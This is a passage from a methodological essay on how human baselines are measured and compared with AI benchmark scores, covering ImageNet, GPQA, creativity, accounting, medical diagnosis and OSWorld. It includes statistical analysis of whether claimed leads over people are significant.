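Later accounts often leave out how few people the organizers tested. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human" and credits a different system, ResNet, with being the first to beat it. ResNet's error rate was 3.57%, and chance in the selection of the 1,500 images would not easily explain its lead over the first annotator. But that lead does not show whether ResNet would beat a second or third person with the same training.

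*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with five people and better labels. Three of the five first marked each of 182,597 predictions from 72 models as right or wrong. An image could therefore have several correct labels, such as desk, keyboard and mouse, and 18.2% of the ImageNet images did.

All five people then trained for about two months, partly on dog breeds and other groups they found hard to tell apart. In the test, each person and system gave one answer per image, which counted as correct if it matched any accepted label. Half of the 2,000 images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the paper's authors had collected in nearly the same way.

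| Person or system | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| FixRes, the best system tested | 95.5% | 89.6% |

The five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the systems of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy began. By 2020, the best system was slightly above the five people's average of 95.2% on ImageNet, although three of them still beat it. All five beat it on ImageNetV2, where its accuracy was almost six points lower than on ImageNet and theirs barely changed.

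One weakness of the study is that all five people tested also wrote the paper and decided which answers counted as correct. As a precaution, they could not see which answers were their own in the final review, and they mixed in predictions from models. Persons A, B and C had seen the test images during the earlier review, but they waited six months before starting their training. D and E had never seen the images, and both still scored higher than FixRes.

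The original 5.1% was measured with five guesses per image and the new results with one, so the new results don't show that the original figure was wrong. Allowing five guesses makes some distinctions trivial. For instance, ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a system that recognizes a turtle can name all five. A system could therefore beat the first annotator when given five guesses but lose to these five people when given one.

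The labels are still changing. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the collection that supplied the ImageNet half of Shankar and colleagues' images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that 33.3% of images had more than one valid label, compared with 18.2% in the earlier study. Their new labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for conventionally trained systems, but by 5 to 6 points for language models that can process images. To compare today's systems with the five people from 2020, we would have to score the people's answers against the new labels too.

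### GPQA: how choosing questions changes the expert score

GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts with PhDs in the relevant field scored 65% when GPQA's creators tested them. The experts' score rises to 74% if we discount the errors they identified themselves. The best model at the time scored 39%.

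The 65% is the fairer baseline for a parity claim, because a system's score isn't adjusted for mistakes it could recognize afterwards. The 74%, which discounts such mistakes by the experts, is the more useful estimate of what they knew.

Neither figure applies directly to GPQA Diamond, the smaller set on which developers now usually report results. It consists of questions that experts tended to answer correctly. Selecting questions this way was a reasonable method of removing faulty ones, since experts will often disagree with a wrong official answer, but it also raises the expert score.

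Suppose two experts each answer the same 100 questions. An expert has an 80% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, so experts average 65%. If we keep only the questions that both experts got right, about 32 of the easier questions and 12 or 13 of the harder ones remain. Both experts score 100% on this smaller set because we removed every question that either of them missed.

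New experts would average about 72% on the smaller set. The rise from 65% to 72% occurs because the remaining questions are easier on average. The rest of the rise, from 72% to 100%, comes from lucky answers that new experts would not repeat. A selection rule used in practice may be less strict, but it would still inflate the original experts' score.

A baseline for Diamond should come from experts whose answers played no part in choosing the questions. The original 65% is too low for Diamond because it includes harder questions that Diamond leaves out. The usual expert average for Diamond is about 70%, but easier questions could explain the whole difference, so the higher figure doesn't mean the experts behind it were better.

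Leading models now score far above both figures, so the choice no longer affects whether they have reached parity, but it did affect when systems reached it. A model that scored 68% on Diamond would have passed the 65% baseline but not the 70% one.

### When nobody measured people

Some comparisons use a human baseline of 100% because the tasks were designed to be doable. Margondai and colleagues do this for two benchmarks in a chart of human and AI performance, noting that people routinely perform the tasks. One benchmark is TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company in which the best AI agents complete about 30% of tasks on their own. The other covers household tasks, on which robots succeed 12% of the time.

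An assumed human score of 100% describes the tasks rather than any group of people. It isn't based on anyone's attempts, so it has no standard error, and it doesn't account for the mistakes people make on tasks well within their ability.

When researchers test people on such tasks, the scores are usually below 100%. Margondai and colleagues themselves cite two examples. Human respondents scored 92% on GAIA, a set of questions meant to be conceptually simple for people. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, essentially every task was solved by at least some people, but only 62% of 13,405 human attempts succeeded. A baseline of 100%, assumed because every puzzle was solvable, would have been 38 points above that success rate.

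Assuming that people would score 100% makes AI systems look worse than a measured baseline would. Under the point-score rule, a system could reach parity only with a perfect score, so a single label error might prevent parity. No system could surpass people, because no score is higher than 100%.

The assumption probably matters little in the chart, because scores of 30% and 12% are likely below any realistic human score on everyday tasks. It would matter much more for a system that scored 90%, because people might score higher or lower than that.

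If no human baseline was measured, even a small study would be better than none. If people attempted 50 randomly chosen tasks and succeeded on 45, their true success rate would probably be between about 79% and 96%. That range is too wide to judge whether a system that scored 90% has reached parity, but it is enough to show that a system that scored 30% is behind. Without such a study, a developer can report its system's score and leave out the comparison with people.

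### Keep the first figure or switch to a better one?

Fixing the creators' figure before anyone tests a system, and then keeping it, can make the choice less arbitrary. Everyone has the same target, and results from different years remain comparable. It also prevents developers from searching for an easy baseline after seeing their scores, and sceptics from raising the baseline after each success by recruiting more careful people. The second risk is real, since Stolcke and Droppo could see no natural limit to the effort people might put into a transcript.

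This policy works fairly well for ImageNet because it gives a clear answer, which is that systems beat the 5.1% human error rate in 2015. But the organizers had measured two people, so somebody still had to decide whose result to use.

Keeping the accepted figure works badly for Switchboard. Before 2016, the accepted human error rate was 4%, with no data behind it. If researchers had kept that figure, IBM's newer system, which had a published error rate of 4.3%, would have remained below human level. Yet when Faria and colleagues scored both against the corrected transcript, the system made about half as many errors as the best human transcription service.

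The alternative is to switch to a new human figure whenever a better study appears. A parity claim is partly a claim about people, so keeping a figure we know is wrong makes little sense. Faria et al. and Shankar et al. support this view. Both corrected the official answers and scored people and systems against the same corrected answers, which made their comparisons more informative than the earlier ones.

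A later study can improve on an earlier one by measuring the same kind of performance more accurately, or by testing people who are more skilled or take more care. IBM's study mostly did the second. It found that selected transcribers made fewer errors when they took more time, which doesn't show that Microsoft had mismeasured routine transcription on Switchboard. Treating IBM's 5.1% as a correction of Microsoft's 5.9% hides this difference. By the same reasoning, Microsoft's 2017 claim would also be invalidated if a still more careful team later reached 4.5%.

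The best default is to choose a baseline in advance and replace it only when a later study finds a specific fault, such as wrong official answers, too few people or a different set of questions. Whoever replaces it should also rescore the systems under the new conditions. If a later study tests more skilled or more careful people, its result should become a second baseline alongside the first.

When no measured baseline exists, a developer can reasonably create one if it settles the procedure before comparing results and publishes the human answers. Microsoft did some of this in 2016 by submitting its transcribers' work to a public data archive. Under the point-score rule, it could then claim parity with routine professional transcription on Switchboard, and IBM's later study would show that careful transcribers were still ahead.

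## Which people, working under which conditions, should the system be compared with?

A system can beat one group of people and fall short of another on the same test, as happened on *MANBench*, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the questions to 575 Chinese participants of many ages and reported the average and best human scores for each of nine tasks. The table compares the human scores on three of these tasks with those of InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, one of the stronger open models they tested.

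| Task | Average human score | Best human score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the missing piece of an image | 81.6% | 100% | 45.6% |
| Interpreting an image together with text | 76.5% | 89.0% | 84.6% |
| Subject knowledge | 37.1% | 74.8% | 80.0% |

The model scored 59.8% overall, while the average person scored 62.3% and the best human score was 90.9%. It was worse than the average person at finding the missing piece, between the average and best human scores on images with text, and above the best human score on subject knowledge. The model is long out of date, but the same choice of comparison arises for any system that scores between the average person and the best one.

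### What each comparison supports

A system that beats the human average would probably do better than a person picked at random from the population the researchers sampled. How much that tells us depends on the task. On MANBench's knowledge questions, which cover subjects such as biology and engineering, random guessing would earn 25%, so people who averaged 37% probably knew few of the answers. A system could outscore them and still know less biology than a biology student.

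Beating trained professionals is evidence that a system can match them at work, at least for the kind of work in the test. Employers and patients usually care about this comparison, because their alternative to the system is a professional rather than a random adult. It is weaker evidence about human ability in general, since most people haven't practised the task as professionals have.

Beating the best performer supports the strongest claim, that the system is better than anyone who took the test, but this is also the hardest claim to establish. The best score in a sample tends to rise with the number of people tested and, as with IBM's best transcriber, it includes some luck. Each MANBench participant answered about 131 questions. If 575 people of equal ability each answered that many and averaged 62%, the luckiest of them would score about 75%. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring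 a system to match the sample maximum, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Retesting the top scorers on new questions would remove most of the luck, though the best person in a sample may still be far from the best in the world.

### A creativity test with 100,000 people

In the Divergent Association Task, participants name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program uses statistics about which words tend to occur together to measure how far apart the first seven valid words are in meaning, then averages those distances. Scores usually fall between 50 and 100. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 100,000 people with those of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, collecting 500 lists from each model.

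Several leading models scored higher than the average person, but none scored higher than the average of the top half of participants. A model can fall below that average and still outscore many people in the top half, because in a bell-shaped distribution the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile. When the researchers raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, its average score of 85.6 was higher than 72% of the human scores, so it beat everyone in the bottom half and about 44% of the people in the top half.

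The top half also benefits from some luck, because the researchers chose it by scores on this same test, while each model's figure averages all its valid lists. The comparison with the overall average avoids this problem because it includes everyone.

Even the overall average may not represent typical adults. The participants had heard about the study from news articles, social media or other people, and took the test on its website. The researchers balanced the sample by age and sex, but people who seek out a creativity test may be more creative than most. If so, the average is a little too high, and the models' lead over typical adults is larger than it appears.

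The sample can't show how the models compare with professional writers, because the researchers had no information about occupations. They did compare haiku and film synopses by three models with human texts from a poetry website and a film database. The human authors scored higher on the main measure, which again rewards distance in meaning. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues suggest that these authors probably had more writing skill than the volunteers. That may well be part of the reason, but the task also changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from skill.

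They also conclude that fears of AI replacing creative professionals are premature. The evidence is thin, since they identified no professionals among the people who took the word test, and the newest models they tested date from mid-2025. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, a later comparison of people and 35 models on the same test, suggests that scores improve less and less as models get larger, which would make it less likely that size alone could suddenly lift a model past the top scorers.

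Scoring one list at a time also misses how often the same words recur across lists. About 70% of GPT-4's lists at its normal setting contained the word "microscope", while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists. A model's lists can therefore each score above average but together offer much less variety than lists from the same number of people.

### Twelve accountants and a perfect score

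*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) gives a recent example of a baseline from professionals. Mercor, a company that sells evaluation work, hired 12 licensed accountants to complete four scenarios based on a month-end close, the routine in which a company finalizes its accounts for the month. The accountants had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results, without help from AI.

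The accountants averaged about 37%, and the best attempts reached about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, beating both, so the choice between the two baselines affects only when AI systems passed people. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in the spring of 2025. GPT-5 scored about 69%, far above the average but below the best human attempts.

Barton's headline says that AI now outperforms "junior accountants", but the participants had an average of five and a half years' experience, and many employers would not call someone with that much experience junior. The task writers had expected junior accountants to score 30% and mid-level ones 55%, and the participants' average score was closer to the junior estimate. That estimate was only a guess, however, so it is weak evidence that the participants were junior. "Licensed accountants with about five years' experience"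 would have been more accurate, and it makes the result somewhat more impressive.

The design of the tasks matters more than the label. Mercor originally built them to defeat AI models, then simplified them for the study. In the process, the tasks acquired requirements that were realistic but hard to spot, and one overlooked number could spoil everything that depended on it. The models got everything right, but small oversights hurt the accountants' results much more than they might in a normal month, when somebody would have a chance to catch the mistake. The accountants' 37% is a fair measure of how well they did on these scenarios, but a poor estimate of how much of their ordinary work is correct.

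The accountants in the study also had no coworkers to ask and no knowledge of the company from previous months, both of which accountants usually rely on. Barton accepts that the tasks tested what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out work such as talking to clients. Mercor benefits from interest in human baselines and benchmarks, although it did not build the winning model and Barton states most of these limitations openly. The results are strong evidence that Opus 5 is better than experienced accountants working alone on tasks like these four, but we can learn little from them about the rest of the job.

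### A representative sample or experts?

Burnell and colleagues propose as a baseline a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want the sample to be broad enough to cover the full range of human abilities. They also want the results to be informative about real situations, which require knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults and sharpen through formal education.

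This suits the proposed tests, which measure faculties such as memory and attention. Paying attention is not a profession like accounting, so there is no obvious group of experts to use instead.

The education requirement is harder to defend as part of a definition of "human-level". It leaves out a large share of the world's adults, and probably raises the baseline on most tests. That is acceptable if the claim names the group. A system that scores at the group's median has matched a typical adult with a secondary education, which is a slightly higher standard than matching a typical adult.

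A representative sample of adults is a poor comparison for specialist tests. Most adults would score barely above chance on GPQA's science questions, so a system could beat them with a score too low for any chemist to trust. This is why Margondai and colleagues concentrate on expert baselines. One of their examples is GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and judged the finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. They rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's on just under half of the tasks. The same model would probably have beaten a random sample of adults on nearly every task, but that result would not help an engineering firm decide whether to use it.

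Expert baselines have their own weaknesses. Experts are expensive, so the samples are usually small, and "expert" can mean anyone from a recent graduate to a leader in the field. Judges can also disagree, and Margondai and colleagues note that agreement among GDPval's graders was limited. They also point out that many of the best-known results come from companies testing their own systems.

The best comparison group is usually the one named in the claim. A developer that claims its system has the reasoning ability of an ordinary adult should test ordinary adults. If it claims the system can do a job, it should test the people who would otherwise do that job, under their normal working conditions. Microsoft's work on medical diagnosis shows how much those conditions can matter.

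### Doctors with and without reference materials

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues presented MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays several doctors who debate a case. They tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The test-taker starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to a diagnosis. Another language model, with access to the full case file, supplies the answers and test results.

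The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same interface as MAI-DxO and got 19.9% of their diagnoses right, with the best doctor scoring 41%. Different versions of MAI-DxO scored between 79.9% and 85.5%.

The doctors could not use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban these, because the cases are available online and a doctor who searched for the symptoms might have found the published answer. To guard against the system having seen the answers, they also kept the 56 most recent cases hidden during development, and most of those had appeared after the models' training data ended. The doctors worked only on these 56 cases, while the main results for the system cover all 304. This mismatch didn't help the system, which tended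 to do better on the recent cases.

Even so, the ban on looking things up hurt the doctors more than the model. A doctor without a search engine has to remember a rare disease or miss it. A language model was trained on an enormous amount of medical text, so it loses much less when it can't look things up. Nori et al. acknowledge that doctors can normally consult guidelines, textbooks and colleagues.

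In a new version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, the doctors could use reference materials. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), generalists with these materials got 36.1% of the complex cases right, while those without them got 22%. The system, now running on GPT-5, scored 83.2%. The researchers also added 325 more ordinary cases of emergency department patients. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the doctors could use reference materials on these too.

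| Study and cases | Reference materials? | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, complex cases | no | 19.9% | 79.9% to 85.5% |
| 2026, complex cases | no | 22% | 83.2% |
| 2026, complex cases | yes | 36.1% | 83.2% |
| 2026, emergency cases | yes | 46.8% | 80.3% |

If the doctors with and without reference materials were otherwise similar, the materials raised their score by about 14 points and reduced the system's lead from 61 points to 47. The headline figure of "up to 4 times more accurate" applies only to the comparison with doctors who had no reference materials. The system was still about 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who had them.

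### Generalists on specialists' cases

Both studies tested generalists. Of the 21 doctors in the 2025 study, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The journal selects its cases because they are difficult and instructive. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that such patients would normally see specialists or whole teams, who did not take part. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer is supposed to refer the patient, so a doctor who can't name the exact cancer hasn't necessarily failed at the job.

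Nori and colleagues defend testing generalists by arguing that the cases range across medicine and no single doctor could master them all. They leave open whether AI systems should be compared with individual doctors or with hospital teams. Testing specialists would be awkward. If the researchers sent each case to a doctor in the right field, the choice of doctor would reveal part of the answer. If they sent cases at random, specialists would often have to diagnose diseases outside their field. The most realistic solution would be to let a generalist examine the case first and decide whom to consult, as happens in a hospital.

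The emergency cases are closer to a generalist's normal work, and on them the system's lead fell to about 34 points. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that these cases were also selected: they include only patients whom the hospital admitted after an emergency visit and who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. They exclude people who went straight to intensive care. They also lack patients with nothing seriously wrong, so the comparison can't show how often either side would have raised a false alarm.

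Another study, published in *Science* earlier in 2026, found a smaller difference. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, researchers in Boston gave an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, the first notes on 76 real emergency patients. The model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, and two senior doctors did so in 55% and 50%. Two doctors and 76 cases are too few to establish how large the model's lead was. The smaller gap suggests that there is no single answer to how AI compares with doctors, but we can't attribute it to the choice of doctors, because the model, the cases and the amount of information also differed from Microsoft's study.

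Microsoft's results support the claim that MAI-DxO is better at diagnosing difficult written cases than a generalist who works alone with reference materials. That may be the relevant comparison for a patient in a remote area who would otherwise see only such a doctor. Nobody has yet made the relevant comparison for a patient in a large hospital, where specialists are available.

### Matching time, tools and pay

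Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools. This is sensible when measuring ability, because it prevents either side from winning through better equipment. But the medical studies show that banning the same tools for both can lower people's scores more than a model's. A comparison of usefulness should instead let each side work as it normally would. A developer who has the resources for both kinds of comparison should report both, as Microsoft did by testing doctors with and without reference materials.

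Letting people work normally is becoming more complicated because many professionals now use AI every day. A doctor who is allowed to consult a language model provides a realistic baseline for current practice, but the comparison is then between one AI system and a person assisted by another. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped its accountants, but the models alone got everything right, so people could not improve on them.

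Whether people or AI systems score higher can depend on how much time they are given. Margondai and colleagues cite an early comparison on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each task had a two-hour limit, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when the limit was 32 hours. The agents made fast progress and then stalled, while people kept improving. Agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so the point at which people overtake them will have moved. A parity claim on long tasks still needs to include the time allowed.

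A fair comparison may need to give people and the system different amounts of time. In Mercor's study, Opus 5 finished every attempt in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. A ten-minute limit for everyone would have tested only whether accountants can read a set of files very quickly. Burnell and colleagues suggest measuring speed as well as accuracy, which avoids this problem. Readers can then see that the model was both more accurate and faster, and decide how much the speed matters.

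In competitions, working within the time limit is part of the human achievement, so a system should keep to the same limit. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the level of a silver medal, but they needed days of computation and experts to translate the problems into formal language. In 2025, Google's system scored 35 points, the level of a gold medal. This was a much fairer comparison with the contestants because the system worked from the problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit.

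People may hurry even when they have no time limit. Nori and colleagues let their doctors spend as long as they liked on each case, but also asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case, which is a short time for cases that hospital doctors had found difficult. More time might have raised their scores, though probably not by enough to close a gap of 60 points.

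Pay affects how hard people try. A doctor with a real patient has stronger reasons to check a doubtful diagnosis than a doctor in a simulation, especially if the fee for the simulation is the same for right and wrong answers. Nori and colleagues don't mention pay when they describe their participants, and Barton doesn't report what the accountants were paid. Barton estimates that people cost $10.35 for each requirement they met, compared with $0.21 for Opus 5, but the human figure is based on the median wage of American accountants, not on what Mercor paid. On tasks where one missed number can ruin the result, a bonus for accuracy might have persuaded some of the accountants to check their work again.

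## How far above the baseline must a score be to surpass it?

The lead needed to rule out chance as the explanation depends mainly on the number of tasks. OSWorld is a good example because several developers have claimed to beat people on it, by margins from a quarter of a point to almost 14 points.

OSWorld has 369 tasks, such as changing a browser's privacy setting or exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. The test-taker works on a simulated Linux computer with ordinary programs, and a script checks whether the final file or setting is correct. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to recognize that.

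### Where the 72.36% comes from

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the human baseline with computer-science students who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. The researchers recorded how long each task took and whether the result was correct. The median time was just under two minutes, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more.

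The students succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks, or 267 of 369. Xie and colleagues also give percentages for five types and three lengths of task. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks, and the counts in each set add up to 267, which fits one scored attempt per task. The baseline therefore describes how well a single student does on a typical task, with no voting to remove mistakes. Xie and colleagues do not report how many students took part.

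### The standard error of a score and of a lead

On each task, the test-taker either succeeds or fails. If the chance of success is p, the result of one task has a variance of p(1−p). Averaging over n independent tasks divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

For the students, the standard error is √(0.7236 × 0.2764 / 369), or about 2.3 percentage points. Because n is inside the square root, a test needs four times as many tasks to halve it.

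The AI system's score has a standard error too. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the scores is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, if each score has a standard error of 2.3 points, the difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points. At the usual 95% confidence level, a lead is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times this standard error.

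### Four claims to have beaten people

In December 2025, Simular (2025), a company that builds computer-using agents, announced that its Agent S had scored 72.6% on OSWorld, using a method that selects the best of several attempts. Simular described the agent as the first to surpass the human threshold. Its lead over the human baseline was 0.24 points, which is less than the 0.27 points that one task is worth.

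That lead of 0.24 points is about a tenth of the standard error of either score, and an even smaller fraction of the standard error of the difference between them. To show that the lead was not due to chance, the students and the agent would each have had to attempt about 266,000 tasks.

In October 2025, before Simular made its claim, AGI, Inc. (2025) reported a score of 76.26% and announced that its agent outperformed humans. That result does not appear in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the list of results that OSWorld's maintainers have verified.

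OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reported a score of 75.0%, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". In August 2026, Yutori listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. The table is based on the assumption that the students attempted 369 tasks and each system attempted 361, because most evaluations leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive.

| System | Score | Lead over 72.36% | Standard error of the lead | 95% range for the true lead | Clear lead? |
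|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Inc.'s agent | 76.26% | 3.9 points | 3.2 points | −2.4 to 10.2 | no |
| Simular's agent | 72.6% | 0.24 points | 3.3 points | −6.2 to 6.7 | no |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 2.6 points | 3.3 points | −3.7 to 9.0 | no |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 13.6 points | 3.0 points | 7.8 to 19.4 | yes |

Only Fable 5's lead is clear. GPT-5.4 may well be better than the students, but a 2.6-point lead would not be unusual between equally good test-takers. Even if we ignored the uncertainty in the human score, GPT-5.4's lead would be only about 1.2 standard errors.

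By the same calculation, a system needs to score about 78.6%, just over six points above the baseline, to have a clear lead over the students. Fifteen entries on Yutori's list score above 72.36%, but only eight score above 78.6%. The earliest of those eight is Holo3, a model from H Company that scored 80.4% in April 2026, four months after Simular's announcement. The highest score is 90.2%, from an agent that could also write code to control the computer. The highest score without that option is Fable 5's 86.0%.

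### Differences between people

The formula treats the students' 369 results as independent, but the same student probably attempted many tasks. A student who was unusually good with computers would tend to do better on all of them. That would make the effective sample smaller than 369 and the true standard error larger than 2.3 points.

We can't calculate how much larger the standard error would be without knowing how many students there were and how much their success rates differed. Suppose that five students each attempted about 74 tasks, and that their true success rates had a standard deviation of eight points. The standard error of the human score would then rise from 2.3 points to about 4.3. Fable 5's lead would still be clear, at almost three standard errors, but with only two students it would be barely clear.

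### Differences between runs

The formula already accounts for chance variation in a single run, because it covers everything that would change if we drew new tasks and ran the system on them once. However, it doesn't show how much the score would vary if we reran the system on the same tasks.

Repeated runs can show how far above the baseline a score must be. Yutori lists five runs in which Simular's agent, given one attempt per task, averaged 66.0% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. An earlier version averaged 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 72.6% score comes from a single run. If that version's scores vary by a similar amount, another run could easily fall below the human baseline.

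Most developers don't provide this information. Of the 15 entries above the human baseline, only Holo3 has more than one run. The list gives the others a standard deviation of 0.0, but a single run can't show any variation. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast computer-using agents work, cites Sahu and Pandey's finding that claims from single runs are unreliable.

Settings can affect a score more than either kind of chance. OpenAI originally reported 64.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The same model scored 74.0% with a new option that kept screenshots at their original resolution. That one change moved it from almost eight points below the human baseline to slightly above it. Standard errors don't account for changes in settings, so a claim to have surpassed the baseline has to specify them.

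### Comparing results task by task

The formula for the difference also assumes that the two scores have independent errors, but people and systems attempt the same tasks. If the tasks in OSWorld are unusually easy, both scores will be too high, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that error. The formula therefore tends to make the standard error of the lead too large.

A paired comparison corrects this by looking at the tasks on which only one side succeeded. If the system alone solved b tasks and the people alone solved c, the system's lead is (b−c)/n. Its standard error is:

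standard error of a paired difference = √(b + c − (b−c)²/n) / n

*Agent Alpha* (2026) contains enough detail to compare two AI agents task by task. Agent Alpha scored 64.27% (232 of 361 tasks) and Agent S3 scored 54.29% (196 tasks). Agent Alpha solved 56 of the 165 tasks that Agent S3 failed, so both agents solved 176 tasks and Agent S3 alone solved 20. Agent Alpha's lead is 36 tasks, or ten points. The standard error of that lead is 3.6 points if we treat the scores as independent, but 2.4 points if we pair them.

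To make the same paired comparison between people and a system, we would need the students' result on each task. But pairing would not support Simular's claim anyway, because its agent led by less than one task. Even if the agent had solved every task the students solved and five more, its lead would fall short of 95% confidence, because when two equally good test-takers differ on five tasks, one of them solves all five about one time in 16.

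A paired comparison is unlikely to show that GPT-5.4 surpassed the students either. Its lead, equivalent to nine or ten tasks, would be clear only if the model and the students had different results on fewer than about 24 tasks. Agent Alpha and Agent S3 had different results on 76 tasks, although both used the same underlying model. A model and a group of students would probably differ on at least as many.

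### The best of many submissions

The highest score on a long list of systems probably includes some luck, as does the best human score in a sample. The standard error doesn't correct for this, because its formula is for scores that weren't chosen for being high.

Suppose that ten systems would each average 71% on OSWorld over many runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. None is as good as the students, who scored 72.36%. If each system runs once, the highest of the ten scores will be about 73.3% on average. There is an 87% chance that at least one system will score above the students, and its developer could then announce that it had beaten people.

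The same bias occurs when a company runs its system ten times and publishes only the best result, or tries many settings on the test itself and keeps the one that works best. Outsiders usually can't correct for this because they don't know how many results the company discarded.

For a public list, a simple correction is to demand stronger evidence as the number of entries grows. With 100 systems, we could divide the usual 5% chance of a false alarm by 100, which would raise the required lead from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.5. Fable 5's lead of 4.6 standard errors would still be enough. A better solution is to run the winning system again and use only the new score. But if the tasks stay the same, this won't remove any advantage from having tuned the system to them.

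### The test changed, but the human score did not

In July 2025, OSWorld's creators released a revised version called OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that a team of about ten people spent roughly two months addressing more than 300 issues. Some websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scoring scripts rejected correct answers.

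The system scores in Simular's and OpenAI's announcements come from the revised version, but the human score comes from the original. XLANG Lab took its human figure of about 72% "from our original study" and did not report testing people again. OpenAI also cites the 2024 paper for its human score of 72.4%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) compares scores above 85% on the revised version with the same human score from the original.

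This is easy to miss in news coverage. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* described the 72.4% as the score of the "human comparison group" on OSWorld-Verified, so a reader would assume that people had taken the revised test.

The later *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) records how people would carry out all 369 OSWorld tasks, so that researchers can judge whether agents take too many steps. It does not include a new measurement of the human success rate.

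It isn't clear how much the revision changed. XLANG Lab wrote that it mainly changed the scoring scripts and adjusted instructions only when necessary. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, found that the July release also changed most of the instructions, and that about another 10% had changed since. It also judged that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors.

The revised test would probably give the students a higher score. In one task, the test-taker has to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by an empty line. XLANG Lab concluded that the test should accept the answer whether or not the empty line is also double-spaced. Under the old script, a student who followed the instructions might have lost the point because of how they spaced that line. Clearer instructions should also help people. Repairing tasks that broke after 2024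 doesn't affect the students' score, because they attempted those tasks before they broke.

The students failed 102 tasks. If about 30 of those failures became successes on the revised test, the students' score would rise to between 80% and 81%, and Fable 5's lead would no longer be clear. If about 50 became successes, the lead would disappear.

Fifty seems too many. More than half of the students' failures were on tasks that took over three minutes. They succeeded on only about half of those tasks, compared with 83% of shorter ones, which suggests that many of the longer tasks were difficult for people who did not know the software. This isn't conclusive, because a confusing instruction also makes a task take longer. Epoch AI notes that the original paper did not analyse the students' errors, and assumes they came from a mixture of ambiguous instructions, invalid tasks and low motivation.

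Fable 5 has therefore clearly surpassed the original human score. It would probably also beat similar students on the revised test, but nobody has tested them on it. Just ten corrected answers would remove GPT-5.4's lead.

Leaving out a few tasks can also affect a close comparison. XLANG Lab warns on its *OSWorld* project page that the eight Google Drive tasks may fail to start properly, and Epoch AI reports that most evaluations exclude them. If the students failed all eight, their score on the other 361 tasks would be 74.0%. If they solved all eight, it would be 71.7%. Simular's 72.6% lies between those figures, so if its evaluation left these tasks out, we can't tell whether its agent was ahead even on the original version of the test.

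Testing people again would not be very expensive. If tasks, including the long ones, took five minutes on average, one attempt at every task would take about 31 hours. Several groups of students could attempt the whole test for less than many AI evaluations cost, and the results would also show how much people differ.

### OSWorld 2.0 has no human score

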